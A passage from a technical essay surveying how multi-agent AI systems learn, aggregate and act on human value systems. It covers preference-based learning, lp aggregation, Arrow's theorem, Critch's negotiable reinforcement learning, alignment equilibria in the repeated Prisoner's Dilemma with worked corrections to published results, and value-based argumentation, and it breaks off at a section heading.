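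The second step uses inverse reinforcement learning. The program picks weights, works out how an agent with those weights would behave, and compares how often that agent and the real one take each action in each state. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. How precisely this identifies the weights depends on the choices the agent faces. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, if α expects β to cooperate, it will cooperate too whenever it gives equality more than a quarter of the weight, so an observer who sees α cooperate can't tell whether that weight is 0.3 or 0.9.

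Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on two simulations. In Firefighters, an agent in a burning high-rise balances professionalism (following good firefighting practice) against proximity (saving lives no matter what). In Roadworld, drivers who care about sustainability, comfort and efficiency cross a network of 714 road segments based on part of Shanghai. The first step used 10,000 comparisons for each value in Firefighters and 7,000 in Roadworld. To check the learned meanings, the researchers combined the values with various fixed weights and ranked the two trajectories in each of 1,000 random pairs. The learned meanings gave the right order for 98.7% to 99.5% of the pairs in Firefighters and all of them in Roadworld.

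The second step produced a stranger result. These are some of the weights it learned, averaged over ten runs, and how often the complete learned value system ranked random pairs correctly:

| Simulation and values | True weights | Learned weights | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighters: professionalism, proximity | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.401, 0.601 | 99.3% |
| Firefighters: professionalism, proximity | 1, 0 | 1.000, 0.002 | 99.4% |
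| Roadworld: sustainability, comfort, efficiency | 0, 1, 0 | 0.009, 0.982, 0.009 | 99.8% |
| Roadworld: sustainability, comfort, efficiency | 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.541, 0.318, 0.141 | 97.8% |
| Roadworld: sustainability, comfort, efficiency | 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.148, 0.405, 0.447 | 95.0% |

In Roadworld, the learned policies matched the drivers' behaviour perfectly, apart from ties between equally good routes. Yet the program gave sustainability 15% of the weight for a driver who didn't care about it. Fast roads in the simulation also tend to save fuel, so drivers with different priorities choose the same routes. Observing more trips on this network would therefore not separate the two values.

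This matters little if the program only has to imitate the driver on the same roads, but it matters more if the car becomes electric and the link between speed and fuel disappears. It also matters more if someone treats the weights as a record of what the driver believes and combines them with other people's.

The tests were also easier than a real application would be. The second step used the exact frequencies with which the simulated agents took each action, instead of estimating them from a limited number of observed trips. The simulated agents also followed a weighted sum of their values, which is how the program models them. People may not choose this way, and they have other goals and needs, which affect choices in this model only when two options tie on values. The first step also assumes that everyone in the society understands the values in roughly the same way. Holgado-Sánchez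 and colleagues accept that this may not hold in a multicultural society, and they have not yet tested the method on real data about multi-step decisions.

### Learning several value systems at once

People who share a culture tend to have similar priorities, so a society usually has fewer value systems than members. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that uses this similarity. The program learns one meaning for each value, shared by the whole society, and sorts people into clusters, each with its own weights for the values and its own policy.

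The program starts from a fixed set of comparisons, in which each simulated person has said which of two trajectories is better by each value and which is better overall. It assigns everyone to the cluster whose weights best predict their overall choices, then adjusts the values' meanings and the weights to predict the choices better, and repeats the two steps. Meanwhile it trains the policies and regularly asks a random selection of people about new trajectories those policies have produced. The new questions are necessary because a reward function that fits the original comparisons can still be badly wrong about situations that only a trained agent reaches.

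If the program gave each person their own cluster, it could represent everyone well, but the clusters would hardly differ. The researchers therefore score a solution on how accurately the clusters predict their members' choices and how often the two most similar clusters disagree.

The researchers tested the program on a smaller version of Firefighters, with 15 people who held five different value systems, and on a driving task called the Multivalued Car, with 28 people and 14 value systems. The car has to reach its destination (achievement) without endangering pedestrians (safety) and while avoiding bumpy roads (comfort). They compared the program with two others, SVSL and PbMORL. SVSL also learns clusters, but only from the fixed comparisons. PbMORL, an existing method, asks new questions during training but doesn't look for clusters, so the researchers afterwards assigned each person to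 the best of a set of evenly spaced weightings. They used EQL, an algorithm that knew the true rewards, as the reference for what was achievable.

| Method | Choices predicted, Firefighters | Largest loss, Firefighters | Choices predicted, Car | Largest loss, Car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVSL | 91.5% | 46.7 | 77.1% | 18.6 |
| PbMORL | 92.2% | 1.24 | 89.0% | 1.78 |
| New method | 96.8% | 0.17 | 90.8% | 1.52 |

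The largest loss is the most that could be lost, under any weighting of the values, by using the clusters' policies instead of the reference policies. The extra questions matter because accurate predictions don't guarantee good behavior. In Firefighters, SVSL predicted more than 90% of choices, nearly as many as PbMORL, but agents trained on its rewards behaved very badly.

The new method clearly outperforms PbMORL in Firefighters but only slightly in the Car task. In Firefighters, it found four clusters in eight of ten runs and five in the other two, close to the true number. In the Car task, it compressed 14 value systems into four to six clusters, and what it learned about comfort agreed with people's judgements only 75% of the time. Even in Firefighters, fewer than half of the clusters' policies were exactly Pareto optimal, although most came close. Two clusters with different preferences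 also sometimes ended up with the same policy.

### Combining value systems into one

A city with one energy policy can't give each cluster its own. Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues (2024), in *Aggregating value systems for decision support*, combine individual value systems by looking for the one that lies closest to all of them. "Closest" can mean several things, and a number p, which is at least 1, selects among them:

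distance = (sum over all agents of |agent's weight − group's weight|ᵖ)^(1/p)

With several values, the sum also runs over the values, and the designer can give some agents more influence than others. The method finds the group's weights that minimize the distance. This is an ℓp-regression, a standard problem in statistics with efficient algorithms.

Suppose three agents, α, β and γ, weight equality at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, and put the rest of their weight on personal gain. If p is 1, the method minimises the total distance between the shared weight and the agents' weights, which gives the median, 0.3. If p is 2, it minimises the total of the squared distances, which gives the mean, 0.47. As p grows towards infinity, only the largest distance matters, and the result approaches the midpoint between the lowest and highest weights, 0.55.

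| p | Group's weight for equality | Total distance | Total squared distance | Largest distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.87 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| ∞ | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.35 |

Lera-Leri and colleagues call p = 1 utilitarian, because it minimises the group's total disagreement with the result. They call p = ∞ egalitarian, after the philosopher John Rawls's principle of judging an arrangement by how its worst-off member fares. The mean is a compromise in which large disagreements count for more than small ones, but small ones still count. These labels are a little generous, because the method measures how far the result is from each agent's weights, which may differ from how much the result harms the agent. For example, a utilitarian who knew that γ would suffer greatly from a low weight on equality might not choose 0.3.

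Both extremes also ignore information that many people would consider relevant. The median would still be 0.3 if γ's weight were 0.31 instead of 0.9, and the midpoint would still be 0.55 if a hundred more agents joined with weights of 0.3. At p = ∞, the formula also ignores any extra influence the designer has given to particular agents.

Lera-Leri and colleagues apply the method to survey data from 34 European countries, with religiosity and permissiveness as the competing values. They measure a country's preference for religiosity by the share of its citizens who consider religion important. Among the 12 countries whose figures they print, this share ranges from 0.22 in Czechia to 0.94 in Georgia, and it is below 0.5 in ten of them. If these 12 countries count equally, the median is 0.36 and the mean 0.40, so both favour permissiveness. The midpoint between the lowest and highest figures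 is 0.58, which favours religiosity even though ten of the 12 countries don't, because it depends only on Czechia and Georgia. The figures also measure how many people consider religion important rather than how strongly each person prefers religiosity, so a country with a figure of 0.36 may contain hardly anyone whose own weight is 0.36.

Abia Alonso, Serramia and Alonso (2025), in *Finding Our Moral Values*, discuss how to choose p for decisions such as participatory budgets, in which residents vote on how to spend part of a city's money. They recommend p = 1 when many people have taken part and represent the population well, and p = ∞ when a decision affects a minority severely, such as whether to replace stairs with ramps. Values in between could compensate for low turnout among poorer residents. In Paris, only about 6.5% of all residents voted in 2023. But they admit that the right intermediate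 p is hard to find. The formula can't determine it, because p expresses a moral judgement about how much outliers should count.

People can also try to influence the result by misreporting their weights. If the group uses the mean, β can report 0 instead of 0.3 and move the group's weight from 0.47 to 0.37, closer to its own. With the midpoint, α can report 0 and move the result from 0.55 to 0.45. Misreporting doesn't help anyone if the group uses the median, because β already has the weight it wants, and α and γ can only move the result further from their own weights. A designer who learns weights from behaviour faces the same problem if people know that the program is monitoring them.

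For the original three agents, all three results are above a quarter, so each would lead the group to prefer mutual cooperation to exploitation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If the weights were 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, the median of 0.2 would lead the group to prefer exploitation, while the mean of 0.4 and the midpoint of 0.5 would lead it to prefer cooperation, even though two of the three agents prefer exploitation. Abia Alonso and colleagues warn about such cases and propose measuring the distance between value systems by how much the resulting decisions differ. This measure would fit the purpose better, but it would have to be built for each kind of decision and would take more computation.

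### Arrow's theorem and the problem of scales

These examples use numerical weights, but people find it easier to rank values than to weigh them, and rankings create a problem that no choice of p can solve. Suppose α ranks equality above gain and gain above security, β ranks gain above security and security above equality, and γ ranks security above equality and equality above gain. Two of the three prefer equality to gain, two prefer gain to security, and two prefer security to equality. The majority's preferences form a cycle, so the group has no top value.

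The economist Kenneth Arrow proved, in work he first published in 1950, that majority voting isn't the only rule with a defect of this kind. Take any rule that turns people's rankings of three or more options into a consistent ranking for the group, whatever those rankings happen to be. One might ask three further things of it:

- If everyone ranks one option above another, the group does too.
- The group's order of two options depends only on how people order those two, and not on where they place a third.
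- No single person's ranking always decides the group's.

By Arrow's theorem, no rule can satisfy all of these conditions. Averaging people's rank positions, for instance, breaks the second one. Suppose three people rank equality first, gain second and security third, while two people rank gain first, security second and equality third. The average position is 1.6 for gain and 1.8 for equality, so the group puts gain first. If the two people then move security to last place, the average for equality improves to 1.4 and the group puts equality first, even though nobody has changed how they rank equality against gain.

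Arrow's theorem applies directly to Lera-Leri and colleagues' work with their other data set, which comes from a Dutch municipality. Residents divided 100 points among six options for energy policy and explained their choices in writing. A program combined the points with the values behind each option to estimate how each resident ranked five values, such as cost-effectiveness and self-determination. Any method that combines such rankings must give up at least one of Arrow's conditions. Abia Alonso and colleagues argue that ethical properties should take priority over conditions like these when people combine value systems. That may be a good reason to give one up, but the order of a city's top two values might then depend on where residents ranked the fifth.

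With only two values, the problem disappears because two options can't form a circle. In the earlier example, each agent's value system is a single weight between 0 and 1. If each agent prefers group weights closer to its own, the median of the agents' weights beats every other weight in a majority vote. With three values, the group must choose two independent weights, and majority preferences can again form a circle.

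Another way to avoid Arrow's impossibility is to use numerical scores, which, unlike rankings, show how strongly people prefer one option to another. But this works only if different people's scores are comparable. Suppose α scores cooperation 0.2 higher than exploitation, and β scores exploitation 0.3 higher than cooperation. The sum favours exploitation. If α had used a scale with steps half the size, its difference would be 0.4 and the sum would favour cooperation. If nothing shows which scale is right, a fair rule should give the same answer for both. The economist Amartya Sen showed in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970) that Arrow's impossibility still holds under this requirement, even with numerical scores.

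Adding up scores assumes that people's scales are comparable. Making each agent's weights sum to 1 doesn't justify this assumption, because it gives the same total to someone who cares passionately about every value and someone who barely cares about any. Learning a shared meaning for each value, as Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues do, helps with part of the problem. If one driver's efficiency is measured in minutes and another's in hours, their weights aren't comparable, and a common measure fixes that. But we still couldn't tell whether losing ten minutes is as bad for one driver as for the other.

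### One value system or several

Even when a combined value system exists, it may not represent anyone. In the three-agent example, the mean of 0.47 is 0.17 away from the nearest agent. The problem is worse if people disagree about what a value means. For example, some people associate security with gun control and others with owning a gun for self-defence, so an average of the two meanings might match no one's idea of security. Abia Alonso and colleagues, who give this example, suggest clustering people with similar interpretations and producing a consensus for each cluster, or splitting the value into "public security" and "personal security", so that the disagreement becomes one about priorities.

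Agents can also form such groups themselves, without a central program that collects everyone's values. In a simple model of how opinions spread, from *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence* (Hegselmann and Krause, 2002), each agent repeatedly replaces its opinion with the average of its own and all others close enough to it. If the model is applied to the weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, and agents count only weights within 0.3 of their own, α and β move to 0.25 after one round and stay there. γ has no other agent within range and stays at 0.9. This produces two groups with different value systems, without anyone choosing the number of groups in advance.

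If the limit is 0.65, β listens to both of the others, while α and γ listen only to β. The weights become 0.25, 0.47 and 0.60 after one round, and all three agents agree on 0.44 after the second. This is below the mean of the original weights because the result depends on who listened to whom. The designer of a decentralised procedure must therefore still choose the limit on listening, much as they would choose p, and this limit determines whether an outlier influences the group or ends up alone.

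The case for several value systems is strongest when the groups can act separately. A navigation app can give one driver a fast route and another a comfortable one, and a compromise would serve both worse. When everyone must share one outcome, as with an energy policy or a rule about which side of the road to drive on, the groups still need a common decision, and forming clusters only postpones the disagreement. Groups that act separately may also meet each other in a social dilemma. The pair that settled on 0.25 values exploiting a cooperative partner exactly as much as cooperating with it, so a slight shift towards gain would make it exploit γ.

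Discussion can sometimes reduce the number of groups before any calculation. Abia Alonso and colleagues suggest that a town without detailed data could ask a panel of citizens to discuss and draft a shared value system. Discussion may reveal that people mean different things by the same word, and it encourages voluntary compromise. But it takes time, its results can change with the people in the room, and members of a group may go along with the majority or push one another towards more extreme views.

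### When the people sharing an agent disagree about the facts

Combining weights once and keeping them fixed makes sense if people agree about the facts and differ only in what they want. But people who share an agent often make different predictions too. In *Toward Negotiable Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Andrew Critch considers an agent that acts for two principals, such as two companies or two countries, each with its own goals and beliefs. He asks which policies are Pareto optimal when each principal judges a policy's expected return by its own beliefs.

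Suppose α and β share a robot that will do ten hours of work tomorrow, and each wants as many of those hours as possible. α thinks the chance of rain is 80%, and β thinks it is 20%. If they split the time equally whatever the weather, each gets five hours. If α gets all ten hours when it rains and β gets all ten when it stays dry, each expects eight hours. Both prefer the second arrangement because it is a bet that each expects to win.

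Critch proves that Pareto optimal policies work like this in general. The agent starts with a weight for each principal. It multiplies each weight by the probability that the principal's beliefs gave to what the agent has observed, then maximises the weighted sum of the two expected returns, each calculated from that principal's beliefs. With equal starting weights, one rainy day changes the ratio between α and β from 1:1 to 0.8:0.2, or 4:1. If each principal treats the days as independent, a second rainy day makes it 16:1. Influence moves towards whichever principal predicts better. An agent that keeps the weights fixed misses gains that both principals would have accepted at the start.

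The same applies to values. If one principal stands for equality and the other for economic growth, and the second makes better forecasts, the agent will gradually give less weight to equality. Equality loses influence only because the first principal was wrong about something else, such as the weather, and not because it has become less important. Many people would find this an odd way to settle a moral question, and I think they would be right unless both principals had knowingly agreed to bet their influence on their forecasts.

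Such an agreement may not last either. After two rainy days, β has almost no influence left and a strong reason to demand new terms, so the agreement needs a commitment that β can't withdraw. The principals could also compare their evidence before they start. If they then shared the same beliefs, each observation would multiply both weights by the same number, and the ratio they had negotiated wouldn't change.

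## What happens when each agent follows its own values

A group can act without combining its members' values if each agent chooses the strategy that best serves its own values, given what the others do. Montes and Sierra study what outcome agents like these settle on in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and whether they could have done better by their own values.

### Alignment equilibrium and Pareto optimal alignment

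An alignment equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each agent, from which no agent can raise its own alignment by changing only its own strategy. If A stands for an agent's alignment over the whole game and s for its strategy, two agents are in equilibrium when both of these conditions hold:

A_α(s_α, s_β) ≥ A_α(s′, s_β) for every other strategy s′ open to α

A_β(s_α, s_β) ≥ A_β(s_α, s′) for every other strategy s′ open to β

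The definition replaces the payoffs in a Nash equilibrium with alignments, and single actions with strategies for the whole game. If the game lasts one round and each agent's alignment is its payoff, the two definitions are the same. The agents can care about different values, so α's alignment may measure equality while β's measures personal gain. The sign ≥ means that an agent keeps its strategy if switching would give it the same alignment, which matters later because some strategies in the experiment tie.

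Montes and Sierra did not establish when an alignment equilibrium exists, and cases without one are easy to construct. Suppose α values equality, β values inequality, and they play a single round. If both cooperate, β switches to defection to make their wealth unequal. α then defects too, which makes it equal again. β goes back to cooperating and α does the same, which returns them to mutual cooperation, so no cell of the table is stable.

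If the agents can randomise, this game does have an equilibrium, in which each cooperates half the time. John Nash proved that every game with finitely many agents and strategies has an equilibrium when agents can randomise. His theorem also applies to the ten-round game, since the number of deterministic strategies is finite and alignment is an average over paths. But it doesn't guarantee an equilibrium when a designer limits the agents to a few strategies and doesn't let them randomise among those.

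Montes and Sierra adapt Pareto optimality in the same way. A set of strategies leads to a Pareto optimal alignment if no other set would raise one agent's alignment without lowering another's. As with payoffs, a Pareto optimal alignment can still be unfair.

### Two agents that cooperate at fixed rates

The set of all possible strategies is far too large to search, so Montes and Sierra compared two small families. In the first, each agent cooperates with a fixed probability in every round, whatever has happened before. They tried ten rates for each agent and estimated the alignments from 10,000 sampled games of ten rounds. They reported these equilibria:

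| α's value | β's value | Alignment equilibrium | Pareto optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | Equality | Both cooperate at the same rate | Some of them |
| Personal gain | Personal gain | Both always defect | No |
| Personal gain | Equality | Both always defect | No |

The second row is the ordinary dilemma again. In this game, cooperating costs an agent 3 points and gives the other agent 6, whatever the other does. If an agent cooperates at rate p and its partner at rate q, its average payoff per round is 3 + 6q − 3p. On the scale for personal gain, this becomes

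gain = −1/3 + 4q/3 − 2p/3

An agent that wants gain sets p to 0, because it controls only p and raising p lowers its score. When both agents do this, each scores −1/3, although each would score 1/3 if both always cooperated.

The third row may be more surprising, because β has no selfish motive. α defects for the reason just given. β wants equal wealth, and it can only keep up with an agent that always defects by defecting too. Equality is then perfect, at 1, so β has no reason to change. If both switched to constant cooperation, α's gain would rise from −1/3 to 1/3 while equality stayed at 1, so mutual defection is not Pareto optimal. But if only β switched, α would exploit it.

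The first row needs a correction. Montes and Sierra argue that two agents that both value equality are in equilibrium whenever their rates match, because α's alignment is highest when it cooperates as often as β. This holds if both always cooperate or both always defect, since equality is then at its maximum. It can fail at rates in between, because agents with the same rate can still choose different actions. If both agents cooperate one time in ten, their first actions differ 18% of the time. If β keeps that rate and α never cooperates, their first actions differ only 10% of the time. Over ten rounds, α's alignment with equality is about 0.67 if it matches β's rate and 0.74 if it never cooperates, so α gains by switching.

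In a very long game, matching becomes the best reply because differences due to chance shrink relative to the agents' total wealth, while a difference in rates adds to the gap every round. Ten rounds are too few for the difference in rates to reliably outweigh chance.

### Perfect alignment with a bad outcome

The correction doesn't change the most important result, that two agents that value only equality are in equilibrium when both always defect. A bad outcome can therefore fully satisfy a shared value if no other value counts. The agents' alignment is 1, the same as under constant cooperation, so someone who monitored only alignment would see no problem.

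Both agents always get the same equality score, so they are a common-payoff team when we count alignment instead of points. They have no conflict of interest, but they could settle on any of several equally good outcomes, including mutual defection.

A second value can break the tie. Suppose both agents also value their own gain and play one round. If equality has less than a quarter of the weight, mutual defection is the only equilibrium. Above a quarter, neither agent has reason to exploit a cooperative partner, so mutual cooperation is also an equilibrium, and it is the only Pareto optimal alignment.

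Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, however, because an agent that cooperates alone scores −1. The second value tells the agents which outcome to prefer without getting them there. (An agent that keeps its values as a vector instead of adding them up needs a different notion of equilibrium.)

The cooperative equilibrium is more fragile in a repeated game than in a single round. Suppose both agents have cooperated for nine rounds and α considers defecting in the tenth. Defecting would earn it 3 extra points and raise its average gain score by 0.067. The agents would finish with 63 and 54 points, and because the gap of 9 is small relative to the total of 117, average equality would fall by only 0.015. α therefore refrains only if equality has more than 13/16 of the weight, or about 81%. An agent that weights gain and equality equally would cooperate in a single round but defect at the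 end of a long game, mainly because this measure of equality divides the gap by accumulated wealth.

### Tit-for-tat and two other strategies

In the second family, β still cooperates at a fixed rate, but α responds to what happened in the previous round. α cooperates or defects with equal probability in the first round and then follows one of three strategies:

- Tit-for-tat copies β's previous action.
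- "Mostly cooperate" defects if both agents defected in the previous round, and otherwise cooperates.
- "Mostly defect" cooperates if both agents cooperated in the previous round, and otherwise defects.

Only α responds in this way. Montes and Sierra wanted to avoid games in which the first round determines everything that follows, which could easily happen if both agents reacted to each other. They reported the following equilibria:

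| α's value | β's value | α's strategy | β's strategy | Pareto optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | Equality | Tit-for-tat or mostly cooperate | Always cooperate | Yes |
| Personal gain | Personal gain | Tit-for-tat or mostly defect | Always defect | No |
| Personal gain | Equality | Tit-for-tat or mostly defect | Always defect | No |
| Equality | Personal gain | Tit-for-tat or mostly cooperate | Always cooperate | Yes |

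On this account, α's value alone decides the outcome. If α seeks equality, the agents end up cooperating even when β cares only about itself. Montes and Sierra also conclude that when both agents seek equality, giving α a strategy that responds to β moves them from many equilibria to a single cooperative one, which they call clearly desirable from a social perspective.

These alignments can be calculated exactly, without sampling. When β always does the same thing, they are:

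| α's strategy | β's strategy | Equality | α's gain | β's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | Always cooperate | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Mostly cooperate | Always cooperate | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Mostly defect | Always cooperate | 0 | 0.67 | −0.33 |
| Tit-for-tat | Always defect | 0.65 | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Mostly cooperate | Always defect | 0 | −0.67 | 0.33 |
| Mostly defect | Always defect | 0.65 | −0.37 | −0.27 |

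Tit-for-tat does well on equality because it keeps the gap in points from growing. Each time β defects against a cooperating α, β gains 9 points on α, and α makes up the 9 points the next time β cooperates. After any round, the gap is either 0 or 9, with equal probability however often β cooperates, because α's first action is a coin toss.

Equality still rises with β's cooperation, from 0.65 to 0.74, but only because cooperation raises both agents' scores, which makes the 9-point gap between them a smaller share of the total. After ten rounds, the gap is 9 points out of 117 if β always cooperates and 9 out of 63 if it always defects. If equality were measured by the gap alone, an equality-seeking β would have no reason to cooperate with tit-for-tat.

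### Checking the published equilibria

The last row of the published table includes "mostly cooperate" against a β that seeks gain and always cooperates. This pair does not satisfy the definition, because β can do much better by cooperating less.

"Mostly cooperate" is more forgiving than it may sound. If α cooperates in one round, the agents can't both have defected in that round, so α cooperates in the next one too, and it continues until the end of the game. If α starts by defecting, it continues until β cooperates for the first time. When β cooperates at rate q, the probability that α defects in round t is therefore

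½ × (1 − q)^(t − 1)

Let d be the average of this probability over the ten rounds. α's cooperation rate is then 1 − d, so the formula for gain gives β an average of 1 − 2q/3 − 4d/3. If β always cooperates, d is 0.05 and β's average is 1 − 0.667 − 0.067 = 0.27. If β cooperates three times in ten, d is about 0.16 and the average is 1 − 0.200 − 0.216 = 0.58. If β never cooperates, its average is 0.33, which is still higher than if it always cooperates.

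| β's cooperation rate | β's gain against tit-for-tat | Against mostly cooperate | Against mostly defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.27 | 0.33 | −0.27 |
| 0.3 | −0.11 | 0.58 | −0.44 |
| 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.53 | −0.53 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.27 | −0.33 |

Sampling error can't explain the difference, since the standard error with 10,000 games is at most 0.01. The paper's table also contradicts its text, which states that β's gain peaks at low cooperation rates when α mostly cooperates.

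Tit-for-tat against constant cooperation passes the test. Each time β cooperates, it loses 3 points but gains 6 in the next round when α cooperates in return, so β's gain rises steadily with how often it cooperates.

The same check changes the other rows. In the second and third, the published table lists tit-for-tat by α and constant defection by β as an equilibrium. But by always cooperating instead, a β that seeks gain could raise its alignment from −0.27 to 0.27, and a β that seeks equality could raise its alignment from 0.65 to 0.74. The table also omits an equilibrium from the first and fourth rows, in which α mostly defects and β always defects. Neither agent can then improve its alignment, whichever of the two values each holds.

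| α's value | β's value | Equilibria that satisfy the definition |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | Equality | Tit-for-tat or mostly cooperate, with constant cooperation; mostly defect, with constant defection |
| Personal gain | Personal gain | Mostly defect, with constant defection |
| Personal gain | Equality | Mostly defect, with constant defection |
| Equality | Personal gain | Tit-for-tat, with constant cooperation; mostly defect, with constant defection |

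The errors all arise because Montes and Sierra wrongly infer from identical play that tit-for-tat and "mostly cooperate" are interchangeable in the equilibrium. Against a β that always cooperates, the two strategies produce exactly the same play, so α can use either. But β's choice depends on how α would react if β did something else. Tit-for-tat would punish a defection in the next round, and "mostly cooperate" wouldn't.

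Part of the published conclusion still holds. Cooperation is possible when α values equality and impossible, within this family, when α values gain, regardless of what β values. But even with responsive strategies, mutual defection is still an equilibrium for two equality-seekers, though they now score slightly lower there (0.65) than they would by cooperating (0.74).

### How far the cooperative result reaches

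The equilibrium with tit-for-tat depends on β having only fixed rates to choose from. If β knows the game ends after ten rounds, it can cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the last, when α can no longer respond. This raises β's average gain from 0.27 to 0.33, so the equilibrium disappears.

Cooperation is easier to sustain when agents don't know which round will be the last. Suppose that after every round, another follows with probability δ. By cooperating with tit-for-tat, β loses 3 points now and gains an expected 6δ points in the next round, so cooperating raises its expected score whenever δ is more than a half. A designer who wants agents to reciprocate should therefore avoid telling them which interaction will be their last, where possible.

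Alignment equilibrium also assumes that each agent judges a change of strategy while the other's strategy stays fixed. A gain-seeking α therefore ends up with "mostly defect", because if β always cooperates, exploiting it gives α 0.67 and tit-for-tat gives only 0.37. The result changes if α has to announce a binding strategy first and β, which also seeks gain, then chooses its best response. If α announces "mostly defect", β never cooperates and α gets −0.37. If α announces "mostly cooperate", β cooperates about 29% of the time and α gets −0.50. If α announces tit-for-tat, β always cooperates and α gets 0.37. Two selfish agents would then cooperate almost throughout because α can bind itself, even though neither cares about equality.

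The choice of three strategies also limits the result. Tit-for-tat became famous by winning a 1980 tournament in which the political scientist Robert Axelrod had computer programs play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies* (2025), from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, reports on thousands of new tournaments with more than 195 strategies. Strategies that had excelled in Axelrod's setting often failed against a wider variety of opponents. The winners still reciprocated and were "nice", but they were also slightly envious and adapted to their surroundings.

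Those tournaments measured success in points, so their results apply directly only to agents that value gain. The best strategy for an agent that seeks equality could be quite different. Still, it would be surprising if the best of three strategies against a partner with no memory were also the best in general.

### Agents with Schwartz's ten values

Most people hold more values than equality and gain. Researchers have also given an agent in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma all ten of Schwartz's basic values. When the agent followed Schwartz's order of preference among the values, it tended to cooperate. When it gave priority to values associated with individualism, the overall benefits were low.

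Pina-Zapata and García-Rodríguez point out in *On the Quest for an NLP-Driven Framework for Value-Based Decision-Making* that an agent built on the decision model of Karanik and colleagues doesn't work out for itself which values an action promotes. Someone has to list those values in advance.

Their extended version also lets an action count against a value, which the earlier model did not. It derives the weight of a pair of values from the weights of the two single values and an interaction term:

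weight of the pair = a + b + c × a × b

Here a and b are the weights of the single values. The constant c is 0.25 if the values lie on opposite sides of Schwartz's circle, −0.25 if they lie on the same side, and 0 if they lie on adjacent sides. The designer then rescales the weights so that the full set has weight 1. With this method, nobody has to supply hundreds of weights, but it assumes that every pair of opposite values interacts equally strongly for everyone.

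Take an agent with just two values, benevolence at 0.8 and power at 0.3. They are opposites, so the pair has a weight of 0.8 + 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.24 = 1.16, and after rescaling the single weights are 0.69 and 0.26. Suppose the designer's list says that cooperating promotes benevolence by 0.8 and harms power by 0.4, and that defecting does the reverse. The agent calculates the promoted and harmed values separately and subtracts:

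- Cooperating scores 0.8 × 0.69 − 0.4 × 0.26 = 0.45.
- Defecting scores 0.8 × 0.26 − 0.4 × 0.69 = −0.07.

The agent cooperates. If we swap the two weights, the scores also swap and it defects. The game enters the calculation only through the list, and whoever wrote the list had already decided that cooperation is the benevolent action. An experiment with one imposed ordering can therefore confirm that an agent's priorities determine its behaviour in the model, which is worth checking, but it can't show whether people with those priorities would cooperate.

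The result also may not transfer to another game with the same payoffs. Suppose α and β are two companies, and "cooperating" means keeping prices high. The companies do better if both cooperate, as in the original table, but their customers pay more. An agent that gives universalism a high priority should then defect, so the same ordering of values would favour the opposite action.

Pina-Zapata and García-Rodríguez want to replace the hand-made list with a language model that reads a description of each action and estimates which of Schwartz's 19 refined values the action promotes or harms. Their test case is a vote between the two main British parties, with a short text summarising each party's ideology. With the model, the agent depends less on an expert to label every option, but the model learned from texts already labelled with values, and somebody still has to write the descriptions.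 If someone described high prices as "cooperation between partners", the model might well give them a high score for benevolence.

The list has a more basic limitation for a group of agents, however it is produced. It scores α's own actions, but some values depend on the joint action. Cooperating always gives β 6 points, so it makes sense to say that it promotes benevolence, but whether it promotes equality depends on what β does. If α expects β to cooperate with probability q in a single round, cooperating has an expected equality score of 2q − 1 and defecting has 1 − 2q. An α that values equality should therefore cooperate if q is above a half and defect if it is below, but α can't work out q from its values alone.

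## Reasoning about what the other agents will do

An agent α that values equality has to form a view of what β will do before it can act. Katie Atkinson and Trevor Bench-Capon, computer scientists at Liverpool, have developed a way to do this through argument. The agent lists reasons for and against each action, each based on a value, and uses its own ranking of the values to decide which reasons to accept.

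### A diagram of joint actions

The agent needs a model of its situation. Atkinson and Bench-Capon use an action-based alternating transition system, a diagram whose nodes are states and whose arrows are joint actions that lead from one state to another. *Action-Based Alternating Transition Systems for Arguments about Action* uses this model to extend their earlier theory to cases where an action's effect depends partly on another agent's choice. Each arrow has a label for every value: + if the step promotes the value, − if it demotes it, and = if it does neither. The preference functions of Sierra and colleagues also score steps between states, but with numbers instead of signs.

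A label can depend on who did what as well as on the result. Suppose Tom enjoys fishing and Dick doesn't. They get fish whichever of them goes, but only Tom's fishing promotes pleasure. The labels reflect the reasoning agent's view, so β might draw a different diagram of the same game.

For the Prisoner's Dilemma, Atkinson and Bench-Capon count a player's money as promoted when the payoff is higher than 3, the amount the player could guarantee by defecting, and as demoted when it is lower. Equality can follow their rule from another game, that equal amounts promote it and unequal amounts demote it.

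| Joint action | Payoffs (α, β) | α's gain | β's gain | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 6, 6 | + | + | + |
| α cooperates, β defects | 0, 9 | − | + | − |
| α defects, β cooperates | 9, 0 | + | − | − |
| Both defect | 3, 3 | = | = | + |

### The argument scheme and the questions that test it

Every argument for an action has the same form: in the present circumstances, the agent should perform this action to reach a new state, which achieves a goal and promotes a value. For example, at the start of the game, α should cooperate to reach (6, 6), which achieves the goal of 6 points each and promotes equality. A program can find these arguments with a simple database query, because every arrow that leaves the current state and is marked with a + gives one such argument.

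An argument of this kind holds only until someone raises a good objection. Atkinson and Bench-Capon list seventeen critical questions that can produce objections. Some concern the facts, including whether the circumstances are as described, whether the action is possible, and whether it will lead to the intended state. Others concern the choice, such as whether the action also demotes a more important value or whether an alternative would promote one. *Model Based Critique of Justifications for Action*, by Wyner, Atkinson and Bench-Capon, describes a program that generates such objections from a model of the situation.

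The most troublesome question in a group is whether the others will do their part. α's argument for cooperating relies on the arrow to (6, 6), but if β defects, α's cooperation leads to (0, 9) instead. An opponent of this argument can therefore object that β may defect, which would demote both α's gain and equality.

### How a ranking of values settles the dispute

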